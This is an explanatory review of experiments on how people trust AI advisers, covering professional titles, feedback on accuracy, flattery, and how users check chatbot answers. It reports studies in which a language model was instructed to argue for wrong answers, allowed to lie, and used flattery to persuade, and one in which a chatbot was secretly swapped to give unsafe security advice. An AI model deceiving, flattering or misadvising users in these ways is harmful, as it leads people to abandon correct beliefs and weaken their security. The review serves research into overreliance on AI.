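Participants read three conversations in which the source advised a fictional patient. The patients asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze their eggs to preserve fertility. The analysis excluded participants who failed to identify the source.

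| Source | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Patient should take it (1–4) | Competence of the source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

(The first two columns cover the cholesterol and chest-discomfort cases.)

The human nurse scored significantly higher than both AIs on every measure, and the two AIs did not differ significantly on any. The sample was large enough to make this null result informative. Judging by the published standard errors, the "AI nurse" title changed credibility by between −0.22 and +0.06 points. The title may have lowered credibility slightly, but it is unlikely to have raised it by more than a fifth of the human nurse's advantage.

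Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its source. Half the participants read intuitive advice, such as cutting saturated fat or going to the emergency room. The others read accurate but surprising advice, such as eating full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates, or treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 for credibility and surprising advice 3.12. The gap was wider for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for cholesterol (0.20). Doubting the surprising advice about chest discomfort may be reasonable, since wrongly staying at home with chest pain is much worse than making an unnecessary trip to the emergency room.

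The nurse label seems to have raised ratings generally, without making people set aside their own views. Advice that clashed with their expectations lost about as much credibility when it came from the nurse as when it came from an AI. If people had deferred to her in the strict sense, her credential should have mattered most in those cases.

### Human credentials and titles on an AI

The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Shekar and colleagues' doctor label replaced an AI with a credentialed human, and so did Landrum and colleagues' human nurse. Both labels raised trust, as the scientist's name did in the German sunscreen experiment. Only Landrum and colleagues also compared one AI with another, and there the title made no measurable difference on average. Their credibility ratings fit into a grid with one empty cell:

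| | No health title | Health title |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Not tested | 3.53 |
| AI | 3.21 | 3.13 |

The bottom row compares an AI with a title to an AI without one, though the untitled AI also had a famous name. The right-hand column shows that people trust a human nurse more than an AI nurse. The empty cell would hold results for a layperson, such as a neighbour. Without those results, the experiment can't show how much of Nurse Dobson's advantage comes from her licence and how much from her being human.

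People could reasonably treat the title "nurse" differently when it is given to software, because nurses must earn a licence and can lose it, while a company can call its software a nurse without meeting a comparable standard.

Landrum and colleagues suggest three other reasons for the null result. One is that each participant saw only one source and so couldn't compare the two AIs. The same design did detect the human nurse's advantage. However, people already know what a nurse is, whereas they may need a comparison to see what a specialised AI offers.

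Another possible reason is that ChatGPT benefits from being familiar, while the "AI nurse" was new to everyone. If that familiarity came from use, experienced users of AI tools should have favoured ChatGPT over the "AI nurse" more than other people did. Experienced users gave higher ratings in general, but there was no significant sign that they favoured ChatGPT more strongly. A famous name could still reassure people who have never used the product, and about half of the participants had used such tools at most once or twice.

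People may also assume that a general-purpose AI is already competent in medicine, so that a specialist title adds nothing. Both AIs scored above the midpoint for competence but about 0.7 points below the human nurse, so a title could still have raised their scores.

The average may also hide opposite effects in different people. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do." More sceptical people rated the "AI nurse" as more competent than less sceptical people did, but scepticism made no significant difference to ratings of ChatGPT's competence. Taking the paper's regression at face value, and measuring competence in standard deviations, ChatGPT's lead over the "AI nurse" is

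$$0.04 - 0.21\,z$$

where $z$ is how many standard deviations a person is above the average in scepticism. For someone one standard deviation above, the "AI nurse" leads by 0.17. For someone one standard deviation below, ChatGPT leads by 0.25. The title would then attract people who doubt doctors and put off those who don't, and the two effects would nearly cancel out.

Landrum and colleagues think the "AI nurse" appeals to sceptics because the label implies medical knowledge without membership of the medical establishment. This is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory and the correlation was weak (0.18). Nor does the correlation show that sceptics preferred the "AI nurse" to a human one, since the same regression predicts that people would rate the human nurse as more competent unless they were at least about 2.5 standard deviations more sceptical than average. SciCommBites, a science-communication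 website, describes a study with a similar result, in which even people with little trust in health institutions rated arguments labelled as an expert's as more correct than those labelled as an AI's.

### Specialist titles that helped

Two experiments in China found that people preferred a medical AI to a general one. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which 491 people were told about either "DocAI", designed and trained for medical consultation, or "ChatAI", a general conversational system. Participants also read a passage stressing either the benefits or the risks of such systems, and a report that earlier users had found the AI better or worse than expected.

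On average, people viewed DocAI more favourably than ChatAI, had a stronger intention to use it and saw it as less risky. Nearly all of the advantage in attitudes came when the passage stressed risks and earlier users were pleased. In that combination, DocAI scored 1.21 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the other three combinations, its advantage was small or not significant. A title may therefore help most when people are worried about errors and have some other evidence that the system is good. The evidence for this pattern is modest, because the result varied with the method of analysis.

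Liu and Zhang used two invented names, so the general-purpose AI had no famous brand behind it. This fits the idea that ChatGPT's familiarity offset the "AI nurse" title in the American experiment. But Landrum and colleagues' participants could judge the advice itself, while Liu and Zhang's never saw any advice, and a title probably counts for more when there is little else to judge by.

For *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?* (2026), Jiang, Hou and colleagues asked 2,790 people in the summer of 2025 to imagine seeing a family doctor about a persistent headache. The doctor used no AI, a general model (with ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples) or a medical model. Participants rated their willingness to stay with the doctor from 1 to 7. The average was 5.94 when the doctor used no AI.

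| Role of the AI | General model | Medical model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a doctor who decides | 5.24 | 5.58 | 0.34 |
| Makes suggestions that the doctor checks | 5.19 | 5.38 | 0.19 |
| Makes the decision | 4.16 | 4.66 | 0.50 |

The paper gives two estimates of the medical model's overall advantage. The text reports a non-significant 0.152 points, while the regression table reports a highly significant 0.349. The table is probably right, because the three differences above have a mean of 0.34.

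However, the two models differed in more than their labels. When the AI had a supporting role, the general model organised the patient's records, while the medical one highlighted abnormal indicators. When the AI made the decision, the medical model was also linked to authoritative databases. People may have responded to these features rather than to the word "medical". They were also asked about staying with a human doctor who used the AI, not about taking advice from the AI directly. Even with the medical model, people were less willing to stay than when the doctor used no AI.

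### Labels and the acceptance of wrong advice

If people respond mainly to a human credential, a chatbot's professional title may matter most when it leads them to think the adviser is human. Someone who knows that an "AI nurse" is software may ignore the title, but someone who thinks a character such as "Emilie", from the Pennsylvania lawsuit, is a real psychiatrist may trust it as they would a human professional. They would not necessarily discover the mistake by reading the answers, since participants in Shekar and colleagues' study couldn't tell physicians' answers from GPT-3's.

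None of these experiments shows that a label makes people accept more errors. Landrum and colleagues' study can't measure deference to wrong advice because all of its advice was accurate, including the surprising advice. Its participants also judged what a fictional patient should do, rather than making decisions about their own symptoms. Shekar and colleagues did include poor advice, but they measured intentions, and their low-accuracy group mixed wrong answers with debatable ones.

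Higher credibility ratings may not lead to more persuasion. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports on an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages changed people's views about equally whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label. Readers can weigh policy arguments for themselves, so a label might matter more for a diagnosis that they can't check.

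A direct test would fill the empty cell in the grid by having each of the four sources give both right and wrong advice, and participants would choose whether to act on it. Suppose that people follow 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice without a title, and that a title raises both figures by 10 percentage points. Calibrated trust, the difference between the two figures, would stay at 20 percentage points, but overreliance would rise from 60% to 70%. If 90 of every 100 pieces of advice were right, people would follow nine more right pieces and one more wrong one because of the title. The title would do more good than harm if the two mistakes were equally harmful, but more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than nine times as harmful as ignoring right advice.

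## Advisers that are always wrong: what feedback changes

Users who follow a chatbot's wrong advice might trust it less next time, in which case misplaced deference could correct itself. An experiment with a single piece of advice can't test this. Sah and colleagues found that people gave a confident human adviser low credibility ratings once they learned that his advice was wrong. To test whether people respond the same way to chatbots, Jones and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with advisers that had been right every time, half the time or never.

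### Four introductory conversations and a test

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers wrote questions that people tend to get wrong. For example, participants had to say which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). Students in a trial run got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

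Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. The participants knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. After each conversation, which typically lasted little more than a minute, they answered the question again.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. They covered four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. An always-right adviser therefore agreed with her correct answers and disagreed with her wrong ones, while an always-wrong adviser did the reverse. Either way it agreed with her twice, so she couldn't judge it by how often it shared her views. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against her original answer, and the researchers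 recorded whether she switched.

Some participants received feedback, meaning that they saw the correct answer after each conversation. These are the shares who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth one:

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
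| 3, conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, bare answer | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, bare answer | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The experiments used different kinds of final question, which explains much of the variation between them. In the first two, participants were unsure of their original answer, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the third, they were about 95% sure of a correct answer, so the adviser was always wrong. In the fourth, they were confident but right only half the time.

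With feedback, people followed the always-right adviser significantly more than the always-wrong one in both Experiment 1 and Experiment 3. Without feedback, the adviser's accuracy made no significant difference, so the gap between 48% and 38% doesn't show that people preferred the worse adviser. Experiment 3 is the best evidence that feedback caused the change, because the researchers assigned feedback at random.

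Even with feedback, 61% of people in Experiment 1 followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. That is significantly more than the estimated share, about 40%, who would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their own answers.

### A good record makes the next error more convincing

The 67% in Experiment 3 measures overreliance, because the adviser that had always been right gave its first wrong answer in the final conversation. Two thirds of the participants gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% without feedback. Feedback therefore raised overreliance by 29 percentage points when the adviser had a good record and lowered it by 27 points when the record was bad.

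It was reasonable to follow the adviser with the good record. A participant had seen it get four questions right, including two on which she had confidently disagreed with it. A simple rule for estimating a success rate from a short record (Laplace's rule of succession) puts its accuracy at

$$\frac{4 + 1}{4 + 2} \approx 83\%$$

Only two of her four confident answers had been right, so switching gave her better odds. Feedback had taught her how reliable the adviser was in general, but that didn't help her recognise its one error.

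Most chatbots people use are closer to the always-right adviser than the always-wrong one. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, about 66% of users ($0.9^4$) will see four right answers in a row. Users who check those answers would probably become more willing to accept a later mistake.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. In Experiment 4, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer, and the rise to 90% after the AI had built a good record was not significant. But in Experiment 3, where participants started out sure of their own answers, feedback on a good adviser seemed to increase reliance, so trust may also grow when it starts lower.

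### Noticing errors without feedback

Even without feedback, students resisted some false arguments. In the introductory conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser argued against their view, students without feedback adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. Yet students who had met the always-wrong adviser followed it no less in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

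Students' trust ratings showed some differences that their behaviour did not. In Experiment 2, students without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 out of 7), but followed both about equally. In Experiment 1, students rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although most of them had just taken its advice.

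People's ability to resist false arguments also depended on how confident they were in their original answer. In an estimate pooling the experiments, AI advisers were about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if people were 90% sure of that answer, but only about 1 point more if they were 50% sure. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, which is when they are least able to spot a false argument.

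Uncertain students did not become less confident either. In Experiment 1, their average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### High reliance without a professional title

None of these advisers claimed to be a doctor, a physicist or any other expert. People still relied on them heavily, which fits the null result for the "AI nurse" title, since a chatbot evidently doesn't need a title to be influential. This doesn't show that a title would add nothing, because no group had an adviser with one. The word "advisor" may have lent some authority, and Jones and colleagues suggest this as one reason people relied on the AI more than in studies that presented it as a debater.

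Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Of the 386 American adults who took part, 263 made decisions and the others gave advice. Across all five conversations, the decision-makers' final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, a highly significant difference. These figures include conversations in which the adviser and the decision-maker agreed from the start.

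This doesn't contradict the finding that people trust a human nurse more than an AI. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend an assigned answer, which about half the time was not the one they had originally chosen. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". The AI did so in about 5%.

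People also weren't told whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it, but those who talked to a human guessed "AI" about half the time, and this guess made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from what it wrote rather than from a belief that AI gives better advice.

### Arguments, flattery and effortful thinking

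The answers given without reasons in Experiment 3 come closest to measuring deference in the strict sense. Participants saw one message from "the LLM Assistant" naming the supposedly correct option, and only 17% adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% after a conversation. Much of the reliance on these chatbots was therefore a response to their arguments or manner, even though the arguments supported false conclusions.

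Feedback worked similarly for bare answers. It let people follow a source that had been right and ignore one that had been wrong. The source's record did not have a significantly larger effect on how many people switched in conversation than it did with bare answers. People may have learned only whether the adviser's choice was a useful clue, without forming any deeper trust in the adviser.

To find out what made conversations persuasive, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label the tactics in 3,563 of them. When the AI flattered the participant, for example by praising her logic, the odds of success were 1.55 times as high, which would raise a success rate of 70% to about 78%. Flattery in the AI's first message also predicted success after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. This makes it less likely that the AI was just complimenting people who already agreed with it,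 but only an experiment that assigns flattery at random could establish that flattery makes the AI more persuasive. Flattery isn't essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive though it used flattery in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

Advisers succeeded less often when they appealed to experts, research or institutions. The odds of success were 0.56 times as high, equivalent to a drop from 70% to about 57%. The link was no longer significant in an analysis of all the tactics together, and a model may cite authorities mainly when someone is resisting. But these results don't suggest that citing authorities helped the advisers.

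Participants who liked effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade. The adviser's success rate was about 4 points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait. Knowing the subject didn't seem to offer similar protection. Students who reported more study of physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first but were no better at resisting the adviser.

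### Tricky questions and small rewards

The finding that people don't learn without feedback rests entirely on students at one American university, because everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback. The questions also gave people good reason to doubt themselves: across the experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants were not allowed to look anything up, and they had only five short conversations, all in one session. A chatbot that is wrong by mistake might also be less persuasive than one instructed to win the argument.

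Participants earned nothing for being right, so they may not have tried hard. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether money helps. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI system nearly always got wrong.

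In the second experiment, people who received no payment were right 28% of the time without the AI and 10% of the time when they could consult it. Their average confidence was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. Other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those who had the AI consulted it slightly less often than the unpaid group did, and they were right 17% of the time. But they declined to answer only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for people with the same payments and no AI. Larger sums might have had more effect.

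Paying people and giving them feedback doesn't solve the problem either. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. In the third, people received payment and feedback for each question, and wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced their accuracy. The chatbot was much harder to learn about than an adviser that is always wrong, because every participant saw both right and wrong answers. They could learn from feedback that it made mistakes, but not which answers to reject.

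Shaw and Nave also found that people with a lower need for cognition were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers without scrutiny, as were people who trusted AI more.

### Checking and challenging in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells users whether each answer is right, so they have to look for errors themselves. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, mostly from ChatGPT but also from Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, together with the user's next message. In 368,644 cases, the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's message engaged with it. In 28.7% of these cases, the user either checked the answer, for example by asking "What is your source?", or challenged it, for example by correcting it.

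The researchers did not assess whether the answers were right, so this doesn't measure overreliance. Some users who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere, and the data leave out answers that got no reply. The conversations also came from people who had chosen to share them. Still, asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" only produces more text from the same source, not the independent feedback that Jones and colleagues gave their participants.

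The answers invoked research, experts or some other authority 31.9% of the time, but included a web address only 1.33% of the time. In a small check, the program that detected these appeals to authority was right about two thirds of the time. At that rate, they would still outnumber web addresses by about 16 to 1. After adjustment for topic, length and model, users were slightly more likely to check or challenge answers that invoked authority than those that didn't.

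Users challenged answers slightly more often when the wording was confident, but confident wording had no clear link with checking. They checked answers slightly more often when the wording was uncertain, equivalent to 11 checks instead of 10 for every 100 answers they accepted. Hedges had larger effects in experiments, but the comparison is rough because chatbots probably hedge on different questions from those they answer confidently.

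Users may also have learned to be warier during a conversation. After challenging one answer, they challenged the next 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. Most of this gap arises because some conversations contain more disputes than others. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, about three quarters of the gap remained. The other quarter, about 6 points, could be wariness or a continuing argument over the same mistake.

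### Bad security advice after a good start

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, observed both what people did with advice and what they thought of it. Fifteen people who were not security professionals set up a Windows computer for work, using a chatbot described in the instructions as trained in cybersecurity. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for three tasks. The researchers then secretly replaced it with a version trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock.

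Eight people carried out all the bad advice and four carried out some of it. The paper also reports that participants completed 16 of the 30 tasks by following bad advice. These figures don't quite agree, because the first eight people, with two tasks each, would account for all 16, leaving none for the other four. By either count, participants followed bad advice on at least half the tasks.

People often followed advice they distrusted. They distrusted the bad chatbot in 17 of the 28 tasks with a usable rating, compared with 8 of 42 for the good one. One participant who had never configured a firewall followed the instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Lit and colleagues conclude that people rely on an "expert voice" when they don't understand a subject. By contrast, most participants understood why a work computer should lock itself, and they distrusted the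 advice to turn that feature off.

Nobody told the participants whether the advice was good, but they could see whether the buttons and menus were where the chatbot said. Correct directions tended to raise their trust even when the advice was bad. One man's trust rating rose from 2 to 3 out of 5 after the chatbot told him to disable the screen lock, apparently because it had directed him to the right setting. Users can therefore come to trust bad advice when they can check only the easy parts of an answer.

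The setting encouraged compliance. Participants were told to base their choices on the chatbot's advice, had no internet access, and knew researchers were observing them. They also all had the same "trained" chatbot and the same good start, so the study can't show how much either contributed.
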